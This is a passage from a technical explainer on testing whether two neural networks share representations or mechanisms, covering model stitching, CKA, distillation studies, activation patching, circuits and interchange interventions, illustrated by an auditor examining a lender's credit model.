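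### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The analyst joins the first part of one network, the sender, to the last part of another, the receiver, with a small new layer called the stitch, and trains only the stitch. The stitch is usually a linear map plus a constant, so it can rotate, stretch and shift a representation but can't do much computing of its own. If the joined network is as accurate as the receiver was by itself, the analyst counts the two representations as compatible.

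Stitching has an advantage over CKA because it tests whether a difference between representations affects performance. For example, the stitch can undo the stretching shown in the table, but it can't restore a missing attribute that is independent of the others. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links the two methods by using a measure of alignment related to CKA to bound the error after stitching.

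However, compatibility is only limited evidence that two networks represent the same thing. In the lender's file, *a* (recent moves) always equals *b* (recent job changes). A stitch can therefore take *a* from a sender that represents only *a* and feed it into a receiver in place of *b*. The joined network would make no mistakes on the file.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, produced the same effect in trained networks. They took images of handwritten digits and gave each digit its own background colour, so that either shape or colour was enough to identify it. They trained one network to rely on shape, by randomising the colours, and others to rely on colour. They then stitched each colour network to the shape network at five depths. At every depth, the joined network was more accurate on the coloured digits than the shape network alone.

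A sender trained on colour might still pass information about shape through its layers. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it to a receiver trained on grey digits. They also used plain patches to train and test the stitch, so there were no shapes to pass on. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on its own digits, and the joined network reached 100% on the patches at every depth.

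They even replaced the sender with random numbers. They picked a random point for each of the ten classes and scattered 6,000 samples around each point. A stitch trained from these clusters to the shape network also worked.

The results with larger networks were more mixed. Some of these tests used stylised ImageNet photographs, which remove texture as a clue and so force a network to rely on shape. Except where noted, the table shows the accuracy of the joined networks at the earliest and latest joins, and the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

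| Sender and receiver | Earliest join | Latest join | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters to ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes to birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet to stylised ImageNet | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2%, on ordinary ImageNet |
| Stylised ImageNet to ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The random clusters beat the receiver's own accuracy from the third of six joins onwards, but the network trained on photographs matched the birdsong network only at the last join. The stylised network never matched the ordinary one as a sender. Stitching therefore doesn't work for every pair of networks, and its results seem most likely to be misleading at late layers.

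Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked largely because the senders' representations formed clear clusters. When they scattered the random samples more widely, accuracy fell. Geometry supports this explanation. If a representation has ten clusters and hundreds of dimensions, the cluster centres will usually point in independent directions, so a linear map can send each centre to any chosen place. The stitch can then put each cluster where the receiver expects the right class, whatever the clusters originally meant. Smith and colleagues also joined a network to itself and trained the stitch on shifted labels, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers.

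Balogh and Jelasity found that a stitch trained for accuracy can fail an even more basic test. Within a single network, each layer should be most similar to itself. When similarity was measured by this kind of stitching, only 64% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24% in the transformers were most similar to themselves. They think the stitch often produces activations that are unlike any the receiver normally gets but still lead it to the right answer.

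Their preferred alternative, direct matching, trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same input instead of the correct label. By this measure, every layer was most similar to itself. When they scored it by how closely the activations fitted, it also found the corresponding layer in another convolutional network 92.5% of the time. Direct matching wouldn't help with the lender's file, where *a* and *b* are always equal, because a stitch can reproduce the receiver's *b* perfectly from the sender's *a*.

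### Testing what each network ignores

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) responds to these failures by changing the inputs used to train the stitch. The method looks for input differences that the sender ignores but the receiver doesn't.

For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations at the join are almost the same as for the original image. The receiver's activations for the two images may still be quite different. They train the stitch on these artificial images, using the receiver's response to each one as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary images. If both networks are insensitive to the same differences between images, the receiver responds to an artificial image much as it would to the original, and the stitch learns a useful map.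 Otherwise the targets are misleading and the joined network does badly.

In the loan example, an artificial application would match the original on *a* but could have any value of *b*. The receiver's responses would depend on *b*, so a sender that represents only *a* couldn't predict them, and the stitch would correctly fail.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method by joining four senders to the same receiver, a network trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a network that learned features without labels before it was trained to classify, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. They scored each joined network by how closely its class probabilities matched the receiver's own on each image.

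With ordinary stitching, all four senders scored highly in the deep layers, including the one that had learned to use the pixel. With the new method, that sender's score quickly fell to chance, and scores dropped more sharply the more a sender's training differed from the receiver's. Ordinary stitches also learned to use coloured pixels that appeared in neither network's training data. The new method greatly reduced this, often to almost nothing.

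In a control, the stitch learned from the original images' correct labels instead of the receiver's responses. The scores stayed about as high as with ordinary stitching, so the artificial images preserved the information the sender needed. The low scores therefore came from how the receiver responded to those images.

Adversarial training makes networks resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in their inputs. Ordinary stitching had suggested that resistant and normal networks were similar on unaltered images, but the new method showed clear differences. Resistant networks resembled each other more than they resembled normal networks, and more than normal networks resembled each other.

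The general pattern held for other network designs and for a larger set of images, but all the tests were on image classifiers. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no one has a definitive measure of similarity to check the method against. Their best evidence is that the method gives sensible answers when they controlled what the networks learned.

The method would still miss the two-attribute example. Both networks represent (*a*, *b*), so an artificial application has to match the original on both attributes, and the receiver responds to it correctly. The stitch learns to leave the representation unchanged, and the joined network always agrees with the receiver. It never uses the sender's last layer, where the sender discards *b*. An analyst can reduce this risk by trying several joins, including one at the sender's output, and by swapping the two networks' roles.

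### What copying outputs does to representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the mathematics supports the expectation that an observer trained to copy a black box's outputs will develop similar representations. The analysis covers networks that compute logits by multiplying the final representation by a set of weights for each label, as most classifiers and language models do.

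If two such networks give the same probabilities for every input, a theorem shows that an invertible linear map connects their final representations. The theorem requires the representations and the label weights to vary in every dimension, so there must be more labels than dimensions. A language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a representation with thousands of dimensions easily has enough labels. A lender's network with 64 units in its last layer and only two labels, approve and refuse, has too few. Its output depends on one direction in that layer, so a network that copied its outputs perfectly could differ from it in any way in the other 63 dimensions.

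Nielsen and colleagues proved that a near-perfect match between two networks' outputs is much weaker evidence of similar representations than an exact match, even with enough labels. In their construction, two networks arrange the labels differently in space, so neighbouring labels in one can be far apart in the other, but each input is still closest to the same label in both. Increasing the size of the label weights makes both networks more confident and shrinks the KL divergence between their outputs towards zero, but the representations stay as different as before. On CIFAR-10, they also found trained networks that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations.

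The difference in arrangement still affects the small probabilities of unlikely labels, but the KL divergence gives these probabilities very little weight. Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance, based on log-probabilities, for which a close match does guarantee similar representations. This suggests that a high distillation temperature might help an observer develop similar representations, because it gives unlikely labels more influence on training.

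Lanzillotta and colleagues, whose students agreed imperfectly with their teachers, also compared the networks' final features. Their simplest measure was feature alignment:

FA = ⟨φₛ, φₜ⟩ / √(⟨φₛ, φₛ⟩ × ⟨φₜ, φₜ⟩)

Here φₛ and φₜ are the student's and teacher's activations just before the output layer. The angle brackets mean that the activations are multiplied unit by unit, summed, and averaged over the test inputs. The measure works only when both layers have the same number of units, so it was used on students with the same architecture as the teacher.

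For ResNet-18, a standard image network, average alignment was 0.40–0.49 for students trained on the teacher's outputs and 0.51–0.52 for students trained on ordinary labels. For a smaller convolutional network, the figures were 0.78–0.79 and 0.84, respectively. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore didn't raise alignment by this measure. Some of these students began with the teacher's own starting weights, but this didn't noticeably improve alignment either.

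Alignment compares each of the teacher's units with the student's unit in the same position, so it has the weakness described earlier. If a teacher activates one unit for cats and another for dogs, and the student swaps them, alignment is zero even though CKA is 1. Swapped units are a less convincing explanation for low alignment in students that shared the teacher's starting weights, since their units began in the same positions. The scale is also hard to interpret, because activations in these image networks can't be negative, so even unrelated features have a positive alignment. If all the units were independent and each had a standard deviation equal to its mean, alignment would be 0.5. The ResNet-18 figures may therefore be no higher than unrelated networks would get.

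Lanzillotta and colleagues considered the unit-by-unit results inconclusive and turned to CKA. On images, students that copied the teacher had higher CKA with it than students trained on labels, particularly when training data were scarce. Students that copied the same teacher from different starting weights also resembled each other more than label-trained students did. On text, copying often produced lower CKA than ordinary training. An analyst therefore can't assume that imitation makes the representations more similar, especially in language models.

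Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, measured the overlap differently. They trained 20 ResNet-18 students to copy a much larger network, ResNet-152, on CIFAR-100, and compared them with 20 of the larger networks and 20 ResNet-18 baselines trained without a teacher. They extracted the 50 directions with the most variation from each network's final features, then grouped directions from different networks whose activations were correlated, counting each group as one feature. This avoids the problem of unit order.

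| Pair | Features in common |
|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 170 |
| Student and baseline | 132 |
| Baseline and teacher | 96 |

The students had more in common with their teachers than with the baselines, even though the students and baselines had the same architecture. The students also used 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59, while the baselines used 71.

This is fairly good evidence that copying outputs changed what the students represented. But the counts seem to pool the features found in each set of 20 networks, so a single student may share far fewer than 170 features with its teacher. A feature also counted as used if it was active enough, whether or not it affected the answer. The students trained on the correct labels as well as the teacher's outputs, whereas an analyst explaining a black box might use only the outputs.

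### What high and low scores support

Klabunde and colleagues describe how similarity of outputs relates to similarity of representations. If two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer alone accounts for the difference, as in the two-attribute example. But similar outputs can come from quite different representations. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that scores for output similarity and representation similarity generally can't be expected to agree, and recommend using both.

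A high CKA is evidence that the observer and the black box arrange the tested inputs in similar ways at the chosen layers. If the score stays high on varied inputs, including applications from people who recently moved or changed jobs but not both, the observer is a better candidate for further testing. A high score doesn't justify telling an applicant that the lender's network used a particular fact, because the score doesn't depend on what the network does with its representation. A successful stitch justifies even less, particularly in late layers or when the analyst trained it only for accuracy.

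A low score doesn't prove that the reasoning differs. Suppose both networks base their output on *a*, but each also stores much unused information. Their representations might be (*a*, 10*c*) and (*a*, 10*d*), with *a*, *c* and *d* independent. CKA would be about 0.0001, even though the networks make every decision the same way.

To investigate a low score, the officer can use linear regression to predict the output of the lender's network from the observer's activations, on applications where moves and job changes vary independently. If the prediction works well, the observer's activations contain the information that matters, and the low score may come from stretching or unused attributes. If it fails at every layer, the observer probably lacks something the lender's network relies on, though the information might be present in a form a linear map can't extract. A failed stitch is harder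 to interpret, because training may have missed a map that works.

Scores between the extremes have no fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a cosine similarity of 0.95 seems nearly perfect but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. They also warn that changing the representation of a single input can greatly alter CKA, so the officer should recalculate it without the most unusual applications. The officer should also compare several layers, since a smaller observer may perform the same computation at a different depth. Finally, the officer should find out what unrelated networks score on the same inputs.

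## Comparing internal mechanisms by intervention

A network can represent a fact without using it, as the lender's network did with job changes. Analysts therefore have to change its activations to find out which facts affect its output.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that observation alone cannot show whether a language model's answer depends on the rationale it writes. Given the same inputs, a model that determines its answer from the input alone can produce the same combinations of rationale and answer, with the same probabilities, as a model that relies on its rationale. Replacing the rationale can distinguish the two, because this changes the answer only in the model that relies on it.

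### Ablation, patching and circuits

Suppose the lender's network has three units just before its output. Two hold *a* (a recent move) and *b* (a recent job change) from the earlier example, and the third holds *c*, which is 1 for a low income and −1 for a high one. Each unit's value averages zero over all applicants. The network computes the score 2*a* + *c*, which does not use *b*, and refuses anyone whose score is above zero.

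A well-paid applicant has recently moved and changed jobs. The activations are (1, 1, −1), so the score is 1 and the network refuses the loan. Ablation replaces an activation with a neutral value, here its average, which is zero. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. A second well-paid applicant has neither moved nor changed jobs, with activations (−1, −1, −1) and a score of −3. The officer could copy the refused applicant's activations into this second run one at a time.

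| Unit changed | Refused applicant's score after ablation | Second applicant's score after patching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −3 |
| *a* (recent move) | −1 | 1 |
| *b* (recent job change) | 1 | −3 |
| *c* (low income) | 2 | −3 |

An analyst could read anyone's job history from *b*, but changing *b* doesn't affect the scores. The circuit for this decision consists of *a*, *c* and their connections to the output. The officer can check this by ablating everything outside the circuit, which should not change the scores, and then ablating the circuit itself, which should make every score the same.

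Patching *c* had no effect because both applicants have high incomes, so the result of patching depends on which applicants are chosen. Ablating one unit at a time can also miss backup units. If two units both held *a* and the network used the larger value, ablating either one alone would not change the score of anybody who had recently moved.

### GPT-2 and its smaller copy

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) uses these methods to compare the language model GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained partly on GPT-2's outputs. GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, while DistilGPT2 has 6 layers and 82 million. In both models, each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

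The main task was to continue a number sequence hidden among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams measured performance by subtracting the logit for the last number in the prompt from the logit for the correct next number. GPT-2's average difference was 6.11, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the wrong one. DistilGPT2's was 3.75, which makes it about 43 times as likely.

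To find each circuit, they went through the layers backwards and then forwards, replacing each component's activations with their average on scrambled prompts. They kept the components whose removal reduced the margin by at least 20%, then tested the connections between them in a similar way. The circuits alone preserved about 80% of each model's margin. Removing them made both margins slightly negative.

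They worked out what each head did from its attention pattern, then checked this by patching and by testing what information a simple linear model could extract at each layer. Three important heads in GPT-2 had counterparts in DistilGPT2: one detects the numbers, one moves them to the end of the prompt, and one computes the successor. DistilGPT2's successor head was more specialised, putting the correct next number among its top five candidates in 97% of examples and the previous number in only 4%, compared with 87% and 59% for GPT-2's.

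DistilGPT2 seemed to have merged two of GPT-2's MLPs, from layers 9 and 10, into one. The merged MLP had cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 with the originals. DistilGPT2 also lacked two other GPT-2 components. One was an MLP that pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number, so its absence did no harm. The other was a head that earlier researchers had labelled a detector of repeated items. That label may be wrong, since the linear tests suggested that the head mainly encodes the previous number.

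The table shows how much of the margin each model lost when Haskins and Adams removed one head. Multiplying their percentages by the starting margins gives the losses in logits.

| Head removed | GPT-2, share lost | DistilGPT2, share lost | GPT-2, logits lost | DistilGPT2, logits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number detection | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Number moving | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Successor | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
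| Repeated items | 28% | no such head | 1.7 | – |

Without their detection heads, GPT-2 still gave the correct number about 60 times the probability of the wrong one, while DistilGPT2 gave it only 1.6 times the probability. The difference between the models looks larger in percentages than in logits because DistilGPT2 started with a smaller margin. Removing the moving head reduced the margin by almost the same number of logits in both models.

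Haskins and Adams also removed each component in turn from three teacher-student pairs. The average loss rose from 3.1% for GPT-2 to 12.2% for DistilGPT2, from 6.3% for BERT to 16.9% for DistilBERT, and from 0.8% for Llama 3.1-8B to 2.2% for Minitron, its 4-billion-parameter student. They concluded that students depend more heavily on fewer components. But each student has half as many components as its teacher. If a student dropped only the half that did nothing, its average loss would double without any remaining component becoming more important. With this doubling factored out, the student's average loss is still twice the teacher's in the GPT-2 pair, but only about 1.3 times the teacher's in the other two.

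Size may matter more here than distillation. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1-8B and a distilled version of the same size, and tested both on school maths problems. Both were vulnerable to losing early and middle layers, and the distilled version was slightly more robust to losing later ones.

The officer can't rely on similar activations. For example, the last MLPs in BERT and DistilBERT had a cosine similarity of 0.93, but removing them reduced BERT's margin by 77% and DistilBERT's by only 5%.

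The counterparts in DistilGPT2 may also owe less to imitation than they seem to. The three matched heads are numbers 4, 11 and 1 within their layers in GPT-2, and they have the same numbers in DistilGPT2. If the numbering were unrelated, all three would match only once in 1,728 times. DistilGPT2 probably began training with copies of some of GPT-2's layers, which would explain the match. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) started its students this way and credited the practice to DistilBERT's developers. Minitron's developers likewise made it by deleting half of Llama's layers and training what was left. An officer who sees only the outputs of a vendor's model cannot copy its layers, and should expect less correspondence.

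### A score for matching mechanisms

Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score that a program can calculate. It first gives each component an influence *I*, which is the loss from removing it divided by the largest such loss in the same model. It then pairs each teacher component with the student component whose activations are most similar, and calls that similarity *S*. The score is the average over all pairs:

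*A* = (1 / |*M*|) × Σ *S* × (1 − |*I*ₜ − *I*ₛ|)

Here |*M*| is the number of pairs, and *I*ₜ and *I*ₛ are the influences of the teacher's and student's components. The table shows the published scores and each model's margin on the task, which is calculated from the published averages and gaps. A negative margin means the model tends to favor the wrong answer.

| Teacher and student | Task | Score | Teacher's margin | Student's margin |
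|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B and Minitron | factual questions | 0.98 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B and Minitron | number sequences | 0.98 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | number sequences | 0.95 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | sequences in words | 0.94 | 3.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | indirect objects | 0.92 | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | number sequences | 0.89 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
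| BERT and DistilBERT | indirect objects | 0.88 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | sequences in words | 0.84 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT (mismatched) | number sequences | 0.77 | 6.1 | −0.2 |

In the indirect-object task, a model has to finish a sentence about two people with the right name. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to somebody, the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 can do this and DistilGPT2 can't, yet the pair scores 0.92. Haskins and Adams argue that the score measures something that performance doesn't. They may be right, but a student model that fails the task can hardly be using the mechanism that lets its teacher succeed.

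This can happen because the formula counts components that matter in neither model fully as agreement. GPT-2 has 156 components, and most of them barely affect any one task. Suppose every pair has a similarity of 0.95, and the influences match except in the four pairs that matter, where they differ by 0.5. The score is then 0.95 × (152 + 4 × 0.5) / 156, or 0.94. If the four influences differed by the maximum of 1, the score would still be 0.93. If the formula instead weighted each pair by the larger of its two influences, and the other 152 pairs had no influence, a difference of 0.5 in the four important pairs would give a score of 0.48.

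The score also varies with the details of the calculation. For the GPT-2 pair, it was 0.945 on 384 number sequences but 0.865 in a separate check on 100 sequences. Other ways of matching components and scaling their influence gave scores between 0.81 and 0.95. Despite this variation, the three pairs of models always ranked in the same order.

Adding random noise to the student's activations lowered the score to about 0.2, which shows that the score can detect a badly disrupted model. The officer's problem is different, because a misleading observer works well, but by a different method. The mismatched pair is closer to that problem, but GPT-2 uses only the preceding text while DistilBERT uses text on both sides, so this design difference alone could explain the lower score.

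A fairer comparison would use a six-layer GPT-2 trained on the same text without a teacher, but Haskins and Adams didn't score one. Kang and Kim included such a baseline for image networks, and it shared more than half as many features with the teacher as the distilled students did. Without a similar baseline for GPT-2, we can't tell how much of the 0.95 comes from distillation.

### Swapping activations in both models

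A more direct test is to make the same change inside both models and compare the effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines an interchange intervention as running a model on one input while fixing some of its internal variables at the values they would have for another input. The analyst pairs up parts of the two models and performs matching interventions on them. If every matching intervention has the same effect on both outputs, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the more complex one, which means it has the same causal structure in less detail.

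In the earlier example, both networks represent *a* and *b*. The lender's network outputs *a* and the observer outputs *b*, but they agree on every application in the lender's file. The officer takes a base applicant with neither a recent move nor a job change, and a source applicant with both. In each network, the officer copies only the *a* activation from the source run into the base run. This flips the output of the lender's network and leaves the observer's unchanged. Both applicants are from the file, so comparing the networks' outputs on them could not have revealed this difference.

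*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matched swaps after which an algorithm and a network give the same output. The same calculation works for two networks, but the score can be misleading because swaps that change nothing count as agreement. If half the applicants in the file have recently moved, a random base and source have the same value of *a* half the time, and the swap then has no effect. The two networks would score 50% even though they rely on different facts. Counting only the swaps that change at least one network's output would reduce the score to zero.

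Networks often spread a fact over many units, so swapping single units often won't isolate it. A distributed interchange intervention rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of the new coordinates, and rotates back. This can recover *a* from the pair (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2, but the analyst first has to find the right rotation. Swaps can also create internal states that no real applicant would produce, so a disagreement should get the same check as one that arises from artificial inputs.

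Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a method for testing whether two models use the same algorithm without having to describe it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

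This method was tested on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six handwritten algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was almost impossible to tell from their outputs which algorithm they used. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

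On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 on average when compared with Pythia models, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. The method requires access to the internals of both models and a circuit for each, so the analyst still has to find the circuits but doesn't have to interpret them.

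### Training an observer to match the swaps

Analysts can also use matching swaps as a training target. In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained students with three or six layers to copy a 12-layer BERT, which predicts missing words. At each step they took two texts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, copied some activations from *x*₁ into the run on *x*₂ in both models, and penalised the student for giving a different output. With *g* for the student and *h* for the teacher, the added loss is

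Σ CE(*g*[*x*₁ → *x*₂], *h*[*x*₁ → *x*₂])

where the brackets indicate the output on *x*₂ after the swap, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. In their illustration, the teacher responded to a swap in "I ate some ___" with "pizza" and the student with "salad", so training pushed the student towards "pizza".

The best version of the extra training lowered the six-layer student's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.7 to 13.5, and raised its average score on a set of language tasks from 75.8 to 77.1. These gains show that the student improved, but not how often it matched the teacher on new swaps, which an analyst would need to know before using the student as an explanation.

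*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, turned the idea into an explanation method and used it to explain models that rate restaurant reviews. People had edited the reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as making the service bad. The observer learned to match the black box's ratings of both the original and edited reviews. For the edited review, it was given only the original, and some of its internal activations were swapped for those from another review with bad service. This forced it to store its information about service in the swapped activations.

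The researchers then measured the distance between the predicted and actual changes in the black box's output. For a black box based on BERT, the average error was 0.74 for the best earlier method and 0.45 for the new observer. But a version with no internal swaps, which received a label such as "bad service" along with the review, also reached 0.45. Asking GPT-3 to rewrite the review and running the black box on the result worked about as well in some cases, and better for one of the four black boxes, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.54.

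This kind of training could help the compliance officer, because its loss requires only the black box's outputs on edited inputs. The officer could change the job history on some applications, record the vendor's decisions and teach the observer that the change has no effect. The observer's "job" activation would then predict how the vendor's model behaves, but the officer would learn nothing from it about what happens inside that model. The officer may also get worse results than the published ones, since each observer in those experiments started as a copy of the black box it explained.

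A more recent method tries to transfer a known circuit from a teacher model to a student. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) describes experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and smaller Llamas as students. One task was to remember which object was in which box. The researchers paired student heads with teacher heads whose removal caused a similar loss of accuracy. They then trained each student to reproduce the teacher's answers and to increase the CKA between its heads and their partners in the teacher.

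The 1-billion-parameter student was checked on new prompts. The last row of the table compares how strongly patching each paired head affected the output in the two models. The student wasn't trained directly on this measure.

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Answers and circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Average CKA of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
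| Rank correlation of patching effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Training on answers improved accuracy but hardly changed the correspondence between heads, so this student seems to have learned the task largely in its own way. When Wadhwa and colleagues paired the heads at random, accuracy fell to 0.58, which suggests that it matters which heads are paired. Their way of choosing pairs is still rough, because two equally important heads can do different jobs. The method also requires a known circuit in the teacher and a student that can already do the task a little.

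### What a student picks up from outputs alone

Analysts can also test which clues a student inherits by altering the inputs. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built images with up to three clues to the correct class: an ordinary photograph, a picture of an item of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. They trained teachers and students on all 49 pairings of the seven possible combinations of clues. The students had the same design as their teachers and learned only from the teachers' probabilities. The team then tested each student on images with different combinations of clues.

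When both teacher and student saw the box during training, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and tended to neglect the photograph. The teachers also tended to rely on the easiest clue. But students could also learn clues that their teachers had never seen. If a teacher relied on the box, and the student's training images contained a box and an item of clothing that always agreed, the student could learn to recognise the clothing. Similarly, the officer's tree learned to use jobs when it was trained to imitate a model that used addresses.

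A second experiment used strings of bits. The teacher had learned a hard calculation, and an easy clue matched the answer in some share of the student's training examples. The student eventually learned the hard calculation unless the clue always matched, but it took longer when the clue matched more often. This is encouraging for an officer who can add even a few applications that separate moves from job changes. It also suggests that the observer needs more training than its overall error would indicate, because those few applications contribute so little to the average.

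The team tried two ways of making students follow their teachers more closely. Jacobian matching also trains the student to match how quickly the teacher's outputs change as each input changes. It made students less likely to pick up clues that only their own data contained and sped up learning of the hard calculation, but the effects on images were small. Contrastive distillation encourages the student's final features to carry the same information as the teacher's. It gave the closest match in output probabilities but reduced accuracy by around 40% within the fixed training time. A vendor that returns only decisions provides neither the gradients nor the features that these methods need.

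In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for internal changes in Qwen models of three sizes by comparing them before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that writes out long chains of reasoning. They used a crosscoder, which describes two models' activations with a shared list of features, in this case 32,768. Each feature has a direction in each model, and comparing the lengths of the two directions shows whether the feature belongs mainly to one model.

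Most features belonged about equally to both models. Those specific to the distilled models included features for noticing a possible mistake, often with the word "wait", and for checking an answer. Baek and Tegmark then removed features that were often active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This lowered the distilled model's logits for those words but hardly affected the original model's. However, they had chosen features that were stronger in the distilled model, so a difference of this kind was already likely.

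Strengthening a single feature could make a distilled model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" over and over, so at least some of these features affect behaviour. But the study compared each distilled model with itself before distillation. This shows what distillation added to the Qwen models, and an analyst would still have to look inside DeepSeek-R1 to learn whether the same features produce its reasoning.

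### When different mechanisms pass the same test

These tests need the internals of both models, and even then passing them doesn't always identify one mechanism.

The result depends partly on where the analyst swaps activations. Of the networks that check lists of ten numbers, one sorts and another counts. Copying the earliest activation for one number from another list has the same effect as changing that number in the input. Both networks then give the correct answer for the new list, so they pass the test despite using different algorithms. A swap halfway through the sorting would have no obvious counterpart in the network that counts.

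A further problem is that the analyst chooses how the parts of the two models correspond. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. In its experiments, flexible maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result but may miss information that a network uses in a nonlinear form.

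*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that more than one circuit explanation can meet the usual criteria for a good one. Choosing the simplest doesn't solve this, since two quite different circuits may differ in size by a single component. The paper suggests putting more trust in explanations that pass several kinds of test.

If every mechanism that passes the swap tests relies on the applicant's address, the lender can give the address as a reason without knowing which mechanism is correct. Predicting how the network will treat a new kind of applicant is harder, because mechanisms that give the same results on every swap tried so far may still give different ones for that applicant.

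## How much agreement counts as evidence

Suppose the compliance officer compares a layer of the lender's network with a layer of the observer and gets a CKA of 0.8. That score is striking if unrelated networks score 0.1 on the same applications, but uninformative if they also score 0.8. To interpret it, the officer needs to know what score to expect when there is no real correspondence and when the correspondence is perfect. The same is true of agreement between attributions or circuits.

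### Floors, ceilings and a model that never saw the black box

The floor is the score that arises without any real correspondence between the models. The officer can estimate it with a null control, such as comparing the lender's network with an untrained one or shuffling one model's results among the applicants. The ceiling is the score from comparing two measurements of the same black box. It can be below 1 because the attribution method or the model's outputs vary randomly. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from prompts, the floor was 0.175 and the lowest ceiling was 0.913, so the median score of 0.451 was about a third of the way from the floor to that ceiling.

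The most informative comparison is with a model of the observer's form that learns from the true labels and never sees the black box. For the lender, this would be a second small network trained on whether borrowers repaid. Any two competent credit models will rely on income and debts, whether or not one has copied the other. Suppose the observer's attributions correlate at 0.75 with those of the lender's network, and the repayment model's correlate at 0.74. The observer may be right about income and debts, but this is little evidence that it has learned anything specific to the lender's network, which is usually what an auditor wants to find. The lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved, so the repayment model will be least reliable for refused applicants.

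Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, shows how much two models can agree when neither has copied the other. The models in the study identify which web service a stream of encrypted internet traffic belongs to. Abbasi trained copies of one small network on the outputs of two almost equally accurate teachers, A (an ensemble of five networks) and B (a single wider network), and another copy on the true labels alone. Abbasi then scored how familiar each stream was to each model and calculated rank correlations between the models' scores. The copy trained only on the true labels had correlations of 0.749 with A and 0.707 with B.

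Every student was closer to A, probably because averaging five networks makes A's scores less idiosyncratic. To remove this effect, Abbasi calculated

shift = (own teacher − other teacher) for the student − (the same difference) for the label-trained network

where each term is a correlation. At a distillation temperature of 4, the shift was 0.007 for A's students and 0.026 for B's. At a temperature of 1, neither shift was distinguishable from zero. Since the label-trained network was 0.042 closer to A, even B's students still resembled A more than their own teacher, by about 0.016. Anyone who tried to identify their teacher from the highest correlation would have picked the wrong one. The subtraction also removes whatever the two teachers have in common, though, so these small shifts don't measure everything the students learned by copying.

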